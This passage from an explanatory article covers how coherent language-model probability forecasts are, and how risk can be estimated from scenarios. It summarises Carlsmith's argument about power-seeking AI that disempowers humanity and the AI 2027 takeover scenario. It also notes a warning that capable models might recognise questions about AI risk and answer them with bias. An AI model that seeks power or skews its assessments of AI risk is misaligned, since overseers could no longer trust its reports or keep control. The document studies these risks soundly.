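Here pᵢ is the forecast for event i, outcomeᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and bᵢ is the number of tickets the trader buys, negative if the trader sells. The limit on the stakes stops the trader from increasing the profit just by betting more. In the election example, the trader makes $0.10 on two tickets, so the measure is 0.05.

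The same figure measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. A value of 0.05 means that at least one forecast has to move by five percentage points, and none has to move further. Here both would move to 45%.

Paleka and colleagues introduced arbitrage checks of this kind for AI forecasters in 2025. According to Andrews, their measure is how much an adversary could guarantee to improve a forecaster's score by correcting its forecasts, whatever the outcomes. Paleka's team tested selected logical relationships, such as those between an event and its negation or between "A and B" and its parts. They found substantial violations even in models that reasoned at length, and more consistent models tended to be more accurate. The measure used by Andrews and Sarkar covers every logical relationship among a chosen set of events at once.

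### A Dutch book on three forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar asked models about the next day's return on a stock, measured in standard deviations of its returns over the previous 60 trading days. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B, a model that anyone can download from OpenAI, gave three forecasts that don't fit together. The trader bets a third of a ticket on each:

| Event | Forecast | Trade | Cash received or paid |
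|---|---|---|---|
| Return from −1 to just below 0 | 0.4000 | Buy one third | −0.1333 |
| Return from 0 to just below 1 | 0.3833 | Buy one third | −0.1278 |
| Return from −1 to just below 1 | 0.8167 | Sell one third | +0.2722 |
| Total | | | +0.0111 |

If the return falls between −1 and 1, exactly one of the two narrow tickets pays a third of a dollar, which is what the trader owes on the broad one. If the return falls outside that range, no ticket pays. The trader keeps about 1.1 cents either way. To remove the Dutch book, the two narrow forecasts each have to rise by 1.1 percentage points and the broad one has to fall by the same amount.

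These forecasts would pass a monotonicity check, because each narrow event has a lower probability than the broad one. They are still inconsistent, because the narrow forecasts add up to only 78.33%, while the broad forecast is 81.67%. This is the reverse of subadditivity, since the more specific claims get too little probability relative to the broad one. A positive Dutch-book profit therefore shows that forecasts conflict, but not that detail has raised any of them.

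Andrews and Sarkar point out that the trader would make no profit from a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The same is true of an agent that judges an event by its most extreme version, as long as its other forecasts are consistent with that mistake.

### Fifteen models and fourteen questions

The main experiment used 100 pairs of a stock and a date in late 2025. The researchers divided the next day's return into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, and asked about each event in a separate session. They then calculated the profit a trader could guarantee from the 14 answers.

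GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, with an average profit of 0.0021, so its forecasts were typically about 0.2 percentage points from coherence. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199, so on average at least one of its forecasts had to move by about 20 percentage points to become coherent. Rounding can't explain even the smaller figure, because the models gave their answers to four decimal places, which can create a profit of at most 0.00005.

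The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while the most and least coherent models differed in coherence by a factor of almost 100. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings, but the Brier scores alone showed little about how badly some models' forecasts conflicted.

The test doesn't require known outcomes, so it also works on forecasts that nobody can check for years. When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the average profit for the next day's return.

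### Joint events

Adding questions about two events happening together made the forecasts less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B the histories of two stocks and asked about each stock separately, then about combinations such as a large rise in one and a small fall in the other. Including the combinations raised the average profit by 0.0024.

Part of such an increase could come from having more forecasts to bet on, since adding events can never reduce the trader's best profit. The researchers therefore compared sets of the same size, eight events each. In the linked sets, four combinations together made up one of the single events. For example, the chance of a small rise in stock A had to equal the total for its four combinations with each range of stock B. In the other sets, the combinations were spread across different single events, so they didn't have to add up to any of them.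 The linked sets were less coherent, by 0.0010 for events involving two stocks and by 0.0021 for events involving two days.

So the model has trouble making its forecasts of combinations add up to its forecast of the whole. The experiment doesn't show whether the forecasts of combinations were usually too high, as the conjunction fallacy would predict, or too low.

### Headlines, moods and phone batteries

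Naming the company in the prompt made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline about the company made them much less coherent. Whatever the headline implies about the stock, the 14 forecasts should still be consistent with one another.

Directly relevant information had mixed effects. Coherence improved when the model was told how often past returns had fallen in each range, but it became much worse when the model was told to count those returns itself and start from the proportions, perhaps because it counted differently in different sessions.

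The researchers then added short remarks from the person asking. Some were clearly irrelevant, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or that the person's phone battery was at 70%. Others expressed optimism, anxiety or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Most of the seven remarks significantly increased incoherence, and some increased it about tenfold. The remarks expressing a gut feeling or optimism had the largest effects.

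A gut feeling could do this by shifting every forecast slightly in the same direction. Suppose the model would give 40% to an event and 60% to its negation, but the remark pulls every answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. The forecasts become 43% and 61%, which add up to 104%. A trader who sells a ticket on each receives $1.04 and pays out $1, for a profit of $0.02 per ticket, about ten times the model's usual average. A small pull can therefore cause a large increase in incoherence.

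Here the misleading detail is in the prompt, not in the claim that the model is judging.

When the researchers asked about all 14 events in one prompt, incoherence almost disappeared, and the rest was about as large as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its negation together also reduced incoherence, but asking together about two events that constrained each other less closely increased it.

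All of these prompt tests used GPT-OSS-120B, which Andrews and Sarkar chose partly because it had looked especially coherent in earlier trials. The same headline or remark could affect another model differently. The questions were all about stock returns, where the ranges are exact and the answers are easy to add up.

### Why another test found almost no errors

A year earlier, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) had reached a much more favourable conclusion. It used Prophet Arena, a test based on prediction-market questions, to check 21 models and model settings for two kinds of consistency. First, the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes, such as each team winning the basketball championship, should add up to 100%. All 21 scored above 99%. Second, a narrower outcome, such as Bitcoin ending the year above $220,000, should never get a higher probability than a broader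 one, such as Bitcoin ending the year above $200,000. Scores ranged from 90.1% for Grok-3-Mini to 99.9% for GPT-5.

The results are compatible because the tests differ. Models in Prophet Arena forecast all the outcomes of an event from the same material, much like GPT-OSS-120B when it answered all 14 questions in one prompt. That material also included current market prices. Market prices tend to be roughly coherent because traders can profit from contradictory ones, so a model that stays close to those prices will be roughly coherent too.

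The scores also count errors without measuring their size, and they allow totals to differ slightly from 100%. If a model gives 40% and 38% to the two narrow ranges in the stock example and 82% to the broad one, it gets full marks for ordering them correctly.

Together, the two studies suggest that models can usually apply the rules when related outcomes are presented side by side, but make errors when the questions are asked separately. GPT-5 also had some of its earlier answers in its context when it made relatively few conjunction errors about the 2020 election. In ordinary use, though, one person may ask about a flood and another about an earthquake that causes a flood.

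### Training on what happened

One way to repair incoherent forecasts is to train a better forecaster. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 52,000 questions made from news articles and 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. The training rewarded correct answers and well-judged confidence, but not consistency. On new open-ended questions, the trained model, OpenForecaster, had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

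The researchers then applied the checks by Paleka and colleagues to forecasts of events up to 2028. The figures below are average violations on the arbitrage measure:

| Relationship | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B" with A and B | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| An event with something it implies | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| "A or B" with A and B | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% |
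| An event with its negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

The paper reports a 44% improvement on arbitrage measures in its text but 15% in its table. The overall improvement on a second measure of consistency was only 4%.

Training on outcomes greatly reduced the errors most like the conjunction fallacy, but made the model worse at a simpler task, giving an event and its negation probabilities that total 100%. A general fall in the model's probabilities could produce both results. Suppose a model gives 60% to A, 50% to B and 55% to both happening, which breaks the conjunction rule by five points. If training halves every probability, the violation shrinks to 2.5 points, but an event and its negation that used to total 100% now total 50%. Chandak and colleagues don't report whether OpenForecaster's probabilities fell in this way, so this is only one possible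 explanation.

Andrews proposes using the Dutch-book profit as a penalty in training. A developer could apply this penalty to questions about the distant future, because calculating it doesn't require knowing the outcomes. The developer would still have to reward accuracy.

Conditional forecasts may need separate work. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists as its first open challenge whether AI can forecast one event assuming another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. The probability of "A and B" is the probability of A multiplied by such a forecast, the probability of B given A. OpenForecaster's training reduced violations by 15% on one check of conditional forecasts and by 3% on a more complex one.

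### Averaging repeated forecasts

Averaging did little to improve GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. The conflicts among those forecasts therefore had mostly systematic causes.

Averaging worked much better for Yuan and colleagues, whose forecaster combined GPT-5.1 with web searches. Taking the average of ten runs led to 53% fewer violations between nested events, such as a win by at least 1% and a win by at least 5%. It also improved the Brier score by 6.6%. A system that searches the web can find different articles and reason differently each time, so its forecasts have more random variation for averaging to remove.

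Yang and colleagues tested a kind of averaging that takes less computation on 100 events. They asked each model for the probability of "yes" and, separately, for the probability of "no". If a model gave 72% to "yes" and 36% to "no", they averaged the 72% with the 64% implied by the second answer to get a forecast of 68%. This lowered the Brier scores of four of the five models and raised the fifth's. All the changes were smaller than 0.01, which is too small to mean much with so few events.

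### Forcing forecasts to agree

A program can also make the smallest adjustment that removes a contradiction, such as changing 40% and 50% to 45% each in the election example. This always improves the pair's combined Brier score, but it can make one of the forecasts worse. If the right probabilities were 40% and 30%, the adjustment would move the forecast for a win by at least 1% away from the correct 40%.

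Someone who cares about only one of the forecasts may not get all of the guaranteed improvement. Yuan and colleagues scored their forecaster on 1,587 ForecastBench questions and used the related questions only as aids, so some of the improvement went to forecasts they didn't score. Forcing the forecasts to be consistent removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%.

Asking GPT-5.1 to make the forecasts consistent also removed every contradiction, but it made the Brier score 4% worse. In this version, GPT-5.1 saw the questions, the original forecasts and the rules the forecasts had to follow. A model can satisfy the rules by changing the better of two forecasts to match the worse one.

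### Reviewing the reasoning together

Yuan and colleagues' own method tries to find out which forecast is better by comparing the reasons behind them. It has three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes related questions for each original question, such as its negation, its alternatives, and narrower or broader versions of the event.
2. The GPT-5.1 forecaster answers every question separately and records its evidence and reasoning.
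3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the questions, forecasts and reasoning in the group and gives a new forecast for each question.

The researchers trained the smaller model on earlier ForecastBench questions, giving roughly equal weight to accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. They then tested it on questions from May to July 2026.

The Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, an improvement of 9.3%, and the three measures of inconsistency fell by between 82% and 90%. The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table gives the change from the original forecasts, with negative numbers showing improvement:

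| Method | Brier score | Errors in totals that should be 100% | Errors in the order of nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint review | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Joint review, not trained for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Joint review without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Trained review of ten runs of one question | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Joint review by GPT-5.1 without training | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
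| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Forced consistency | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

No other method in the table did as well on both accuracy and consistency, but the two gains seem to have different sources. Most of the gain in accuracy comes from access to the reasoning. Without it, the gain drops from 9.3% to 2.7%. A model trained to review ten attempts at the same question improved the Brier score almost as much (8.9%, p = 0.78 for the difference), so comparing related events adds little to accuracy. Training for consistency made the forecasts much more consistent but didn't improve accuracy.

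Joint review's advantage over a simple average of ten runs is also uncertain, because the gap between 9.3% and 6.6% is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Its advantage in consistency is significant. Someone who needs a single forecast could therefore use the average and lose little, but the case for joint review is stronger when several related forecasts will be used together, for example to compare a narrow disaster with a broad one.

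The method requires knowing in advance how the questions are related, and it handles only negations, complete sets of alternatives and nested events. The groups in the test averaged about seven questions. Yuan and colleagues say that cost and running time prevent them from applying the method to large numbers of related forecasts.

### Asking for several estimates at once

A less demanding method is to ask a model for several estimates in one answer and average them. Jhang (2026) tested this in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* on six model configurations, using general judgment problems instead of real forecasts. One problem described Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and asked how likely he was to both drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. Asked directly, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2%. Asked for five estimates with weights, it gave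 figures from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

The format had no confirmed effect on judgments of conjunctions like this one. Across the whole study, which also covered other biases, only one planned comparison showed an effect clearly larger than the size Jhang had set in advance as meaningful. That effect was harmful, as the format made GPT-OSS-120B about ten percentage points less confident in events that had just been stated as fact in the prompt.

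Five estimates in one answer differ from ten separate runs because the model's input includes the earlier estimates when it produces each new one. In a later experiment, asking for weights as well as estimates raised average errors by two to four points. Using the weights instead of a plain average changed the errors by less than 0.1 points, so the arithmetic did not cause the increase.

Asking about related statements together was more useful. Jhang compared the probability of the combined statement with that of its less likely part, such as Tomasz driving a truck. When GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash judged all the statements in one request rather than separately, the combined statement fell relative to that part by 2.3 to 3.4 points on average. The effect was below Jhang's five-point threshold, and because it is a change in average estimates, it doesn't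 show how often models broke the conjunction rule. Sonnet and one Gemini setting already rated the combined statement lower than that part on average when they judged each statement separately.

This fits the finding that GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when given all 14 stock questions at once. Users can easily do the same by asking about a broad event and its narrower versions in one prompt. But Jhang's character sketches have no correct answers, and Andrews and Sarkar don't report whether the stock forecasts also became more accurate.

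## Estimating risk from detailed scenarios

The scenarios that risk assessors write can mislead people about probability. A typical scenario names an attacker, a target and a chain of causes, and each event makes the next seem natural. Assessors have good reasons to write scenarios like this, but they need a separate way to estimate how likely the harm is.

### What scenarios are for

In 1975, a study for American nuclear regulators broke reactor accidents down into smaller failures, estimated the chance of each and combined the estimates. It traced much of the danger to minor faults, which had received less attention than spectacular failures. Engineers couldn't have learned this from a single figure for the chance of a meltdown. In 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault.

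SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, wants to do something similar for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that writing out the steps between an AI capability and a harm is useful even before anyone adds numbers. It shows which steps attackers find hardest and which tests of AI systems would reduce uncertainty most. It also helps experts see where they disagree. An expert can dispute a 40% estimate for the third step more easily than the phrase "a significant risk".

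An unlikely scenario can still be useful. A hospital can learn from a drill about a ransomware attack on a Sunday night, because staff would need the same backups on any other night. If attacks are equally likely every day, leaving out the day makes the scenario seven times as likely, but the hospital is in no more danger. Someone who dismisses the danger of ransomware because the Sunday scenario is improbable has confused the probability of the scenario with the probability of the harm.

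A set of scenarios can also miss much of the danger. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these methods. Participants suggested that many current estimates are lower bounds, because they cover only the scenarios somebody chose to model. A lower bound can help a company compare defences but cannot show that a system is safe. Participants also doubted that finer detail was worthwhile when data are scarce, since it can give a false sense of accuracy.

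### Burdensome details

*Burdensome Details* (Yudkowsky, 2007) advises people to treat every detail in a prediction as a burden that lowers the prediction's probability. It cites a 1981 experiment in which 68% of people thought President Reagan was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut funding for local governments than to support unwed mothers.

Adding a detail that is 95% likely given the rest of the story lowers the story's probability by a twentieth, while adding one that is 10% likely lowers it by nine-tenths. Neither addition makes the harm itself less likely. For example, adding "on a Sunday" to a story about harm at a hospital makes the story less probable but doesn't reduce the hospital's overall risk.

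*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI companies automate their own research. It has two endings, one in which AI takes over and one in which people slow down and keep control. The authors argued that telling the whole story helped them notice questions they would otherwise have missed, and that concrete predictions would let others check who was right.

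Many readers took the title as a forecast that the main breakthroughs would come in 2027. The authors have since explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year, but that their median estimates were later. Someone who gives 20% to 2027, 15% to each of the next two years and 50% to the rest of the century thinks 2027 is the most likely year, but also that there is an 80% chance the breakthroughs will come after it.

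In 2025 a blogger called titotal argued that the calculations behind the date depended heavily on an assumed acceleration in progress that had little evidence to support it. The authors accepted some of the criticisms and revised their model. The realistic events in the story could not have settled this dispute, because they were not evidence about how fast AI would improve.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

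Yudkowsky later warned against the opposite mistake in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. Someone can make almost any event look unlikely by listing many stages it must pass through, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying the probabilities.

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each one, or about 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 74%.

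Such estimates can go wrong in several ways:

- **Unconditional probabilities.** The forecaster estimates a later stage as things look today, instead of assuming that the earlier stages have already happened. A Trump who had won the early contests would be a much stronger candidate than he seemed in August.
- **Too little updating.** Even a forecaster who tries to imagine the earlier successes may not change their view as much as they would if they saw them happen.
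- **Missing routes.** The event may be able to happen without one of the listed stages.
- **Moderate answers.** People avoid extreme probabilities. If ten stages are each 95% likely, the total is 60%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each 80% gets 11%.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Silver's low total could have been right. If Trump had a 40% chance of passing each of the first four stages and a 74% chance of passing the last two together, the total would still be about 2%. The error was probably in the later stages.

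Yudkowsky also criticised the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman had multiplied the chances of avoiding about 30 possible failures. He responded in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). One commenter on Yudkowsky's post concluded that Kaufman had not made the errors described. Another thought Kaufman had probably raised the chances of the later steps too little, because if the early steps all went well against the odds, cryonics would probably have become popular and the later steps would be more likely too. A third recalled that top forecasters in a large tournament used Kaufman's method all the time.

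The multiplication is correct. The reasoning is a fallacy only when the forecaster misjudges the probabilities or leaves out other routes to the outcome, so a critic should say which figure is wrong and by how much.

Although a long list of stages tends to make an estimate too low, a long list of routes to the same event tends to make it too high. If an event could happen by ten independent routes, each with a 1% chance, its overall chance is about 10%. A forecaster who gives each route a 5% chance gets about 40%.

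### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes the best-known multi-step argument about AI risk. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause a permanent catastrophe for humanity by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

| Premise | Probability |
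|---|---|
| Building AI that plans, understands power and outperforms people at important tasks becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause great damage | 65% |
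| This leads to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

Carlsmith asks for conditional probabilities, which avoids the first error in Yudkowsky's list, at least in form. The premises also contain few burdensome details. Carlsmith discusses 11 factors that could help AI systems gain power, including hacking, money and control of automated factories, but the argument doesn't depend on any particular one. It allows for either one dominant AI system or many.

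The result is sensitive to small changes. If the four middle premises each become ten percentage points more likely, the result doubles to 10%. By May 2022, Carlsmith's own estimate had risen to more than 10%. A shorter, three-premise version of the argument also gave about 5%, so the number of steps may not have lowered the result much. But Carlsmith chose the figures for both versions and could have adjusted one to match the other.

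Open Philanthropy published reviews by 12 people, whose own estimates ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%. Some thought the argument's structure encouraged low answers, because it lists what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. A forecaster could instead list what has to go right for humanity to be safe.

If safety requires five things, each 80% likely given the ones before, there is a 67% chance that something goes wrong. A forecaster could find both this list and Carlsmith's reasonable, although they give very different impressions of the danger. The two results could both be true, because failing to secure a safe future is a broader event than losing all power to AI by 2070. But anyone who accepts both has to explain what happens in the cases where safety fails and people don't lose all power by then.

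### Putting numbers on attacks

SaferAI applied its method to nine kinds of cyberattack, such as ransomware against small companies, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Each attack has its own model, which multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of several steps, each estimated on the assumption that the previous step succeeded.

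If an attack can succeed by more than one route, the method combines them as follows:

P(at least one route succeeds) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₙ)

This formula assumes that the routes are independent and the list is complete. Risk modellers often add a "leak" term for routes they haven't thought of. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that such a term is important, but to keep their first models simple they set it to zero, which treats every unlisted route as impossible.

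The number of attackers and their chance of success may also be related, because easier attacks attract more people. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out weak or strong. Weak AI leads to 100 attempts, of which 10% succeed, and strong AI leads to 300, of which 30% succeed. The average number of successful attacks is 50, but multiplying the average number of attempts (200) by the average success rate (20%) gives only 40. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models assume such quantities are independent and that this is rarely justified. Measuring the relationships is a lot of work, since five quantities have 10 pairs to check and ten have 45.

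The alternative is to ask experts about the harm directly. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. These estimates cover every route to such an epidemic, but they help little in deciding which route to block. SaferAI's papers do not report testing whether the step-by-step method gives more accurate totals than direct questions.

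### Language models as risk experts

Nine cybersecurity experts provided the estimates for one of SaferAI's nine models. That model alone required up to 50 estimates from each person, so the researchers used simulated experts for the other eight models. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five detailed roles, such as a specialist in defending networks, and averaged the answers. A human expert then checked the results for implausible figures.

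For the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' figures sometimes implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' figures did.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. Sometimes they predicted that a more capable AI would help attackers less than a weaker one, although the prompt said that the more capable AI could do everything the weaker one could. In two of the nine models, their estimates implied that the best AI of 2025 would reduce expected damage. This was partly because they gave narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI, which cut off the rare, very costly attacks that raise the average.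 Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated panels more broadly. In the Delphi method, experts give separate estimates, see an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons and can then revise their answers. Lorenz and Fritz ran this process with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, giving each model five roles.

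As a check against known answers, the panels predicted how various AI agents had scored on three cybersecurity tests. Their predictions were off by only 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Most of this accuracy disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the agents and tests, so the panels relied on prior knowledge of particular AI systems. The panels' uncertainty ranges were less reliable and contained the true score in only 39–80% of cases, depending on the test.

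The model panels were also close to human experts on many questions that have no known answer. In one malware study, two human panels differed from each other by an average of 16.6 points, while GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by only 5. Agreement was worse for distant or open-ended quantities. For example, the models' median estimates of sea level rise from melting ice sheets by 2050 under high warming were about half the human median.

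One disagreement came from a conditional quantity, the size of the ransom if the victim pays. The briefing for the ransomware study stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. When asked about the size of a ransom, four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of these figures, $165,000, which is the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. When Lorenz and Fritz specified that they meant the amount if the victim pays, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. The simulated experts' mistake resembles the first error in the multiple-stage fallacy, and a reader would not have spotted it from the final total.

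Giving one model five expert roles is not the same as asking five experts, because the answers depend more on the model than on the role. In the first round, different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 points, while the same role on different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts saw a summary of one another's answers, the differences were 0.5 and 4.4. Close agreement within a panel played by one model is therefore weak evidence that its answer is right, and an assessor would learn more by comparing models from different companies.

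The estimates may also be circular, because the models are assessing dangers posed by systems much like themselves. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models might recognise such questions and give biased answers.

Even perfect agreement with human experts would not make the estimates accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of an experiment in which novices tried biology tasks in a laboratory:

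| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three medians implied that language models would help, but the group that used the models did no better. A simulated panel that perfectly reproduced the virologists' judgments would have predicted a 40% success rate. The experiment tested models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show how much newer ones would help.

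### A worked estimate

Suppose a hospital wants to know the chance that a cyberattack will close its emergency department for at least a day in the next five years. All the figures here are invented. The assessor starts with one route, estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals send the staff convincing emails written by AI | 80% | 80% |
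| Someone gives away a password | 60% | 48% |
| The attackers reach the patient records | 50% | 24% |
| They lock the records before anyone stops them | 60% | 14% |
| The emergency department closes for at least a day | 70% | 10% |

The assessor then finds two more routes, through a flaw in the hospital's software and through a supplier's network, and estimates 10% for each. Adding the three gives 30%, but this overcounts cases in which more than one attack succeeds. If the routes are independent, the chance that none succeeds is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 27%.

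If the routes are not independent, the chance that at least one succeeds could be from 10%, if they always succeed or fail together, to 30%, if no two ever succeed together. Here the routes share a last step, because the same backup systems determine whether the department stays open. If those backups would either work in every attack or fail in every attack, the assessor should count that step only once. Each route has a 14.3% chance of reaching the last step, so the chance that at least one does is 37%. Multiplying this by the last step's 70% probability gives 26%, so sharing the step makes little difference to the total.

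It matters more when choosing a defence. Blocking the email route would lower the risk from 26% to 19%. Better backups that halved the chance of closure in the last step would lower it to 13%.

Next, the assessor adds a branch for other routes, such as a dishonest employee, and gives it 8%. If the assessor uses the simpler figure of 27% for the routes already listed, the chance of avoiding every route is 0.73 × 0.92 = 67%, so the total risk rises to 33%. The 8% is a guess, but leaving the branch out would assume that other routes carry no risk.

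A base rate gives a separate estimate. If 40 of 200 similar hospitals had such a closure, by any route, in the past five years, the starting estimate is 20%. If the assessor has evidence that AI has made attacks 1.5 times as frequent, the chance of avoiding a closure falls from 80% to about 72% (0.8^1.5), and the estimate rises to about 28%.

Finally, the assessor makes a fresh estimate by asking how the department could stay open for all five years. Suppose the assessor gives it a 95% chance of staying open each year, given that it stayed open in the earlier years. The chance that it stays open for all five is then about 77%, so the chance of a closure is about 23%.

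| Method | Chance of a closure |
|---|---|
| First route only | 10% |
| Three independent routes | 27% |
| Three routes and other routes | 33% |
| Base rate | 20% |
| Base rate adjusted for more attacks | 28% |
| Opposite event | 23% |

The estimates of 33% for a closure and 77% for no closure add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong. The assessor should look for the reason before averaging the 33% with the 23% chance of closure that the second estimate implies. The routes may overlap more than the assessor assumed, or the yearly figure of 95% may leave out attacks through suppliers. If neither explanation is right, an estimate in the high twenties would be reasonable, reported with the range from 20% to 33%. The 10% estimate for the original story would have been a poor guide to the total.

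### Which steps have evidence behind them

Some parts of this procedure follow from the rules of probability or have support from experiments. Others are only sensible practice:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Multiplying conditional probabilities | Proved, but the result is only as good as the estimates |
| Adding a branch for other routes | The fault-tree experiment shows that people neglect missing causes, but not how large the branch should be |
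| Treating routes as independent | A convenient assumption that needs checking each time |
| Starting from a base rate | Sensible practice; prompts that told language models to do this had no clear effect on accuracy |
| Considering the opposite event | Experiments show that explaining another outcome reduces bias in people; evidence for language models is weaker |
| Using simulated experts | Often close to human experts on probabilities, less so on quantities and uncertainty |

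The whole procedure is harder to test because the worst harms are rare and everyone hopes to prevent them. Murray and colleagues propose using their models to predict the results of experiments on how much AI helps attackers, and publishing the predictions in advance. The laboratory experiment with novices shows why such tests are useful, because it exposed errors that agreement among experts would have hidden.
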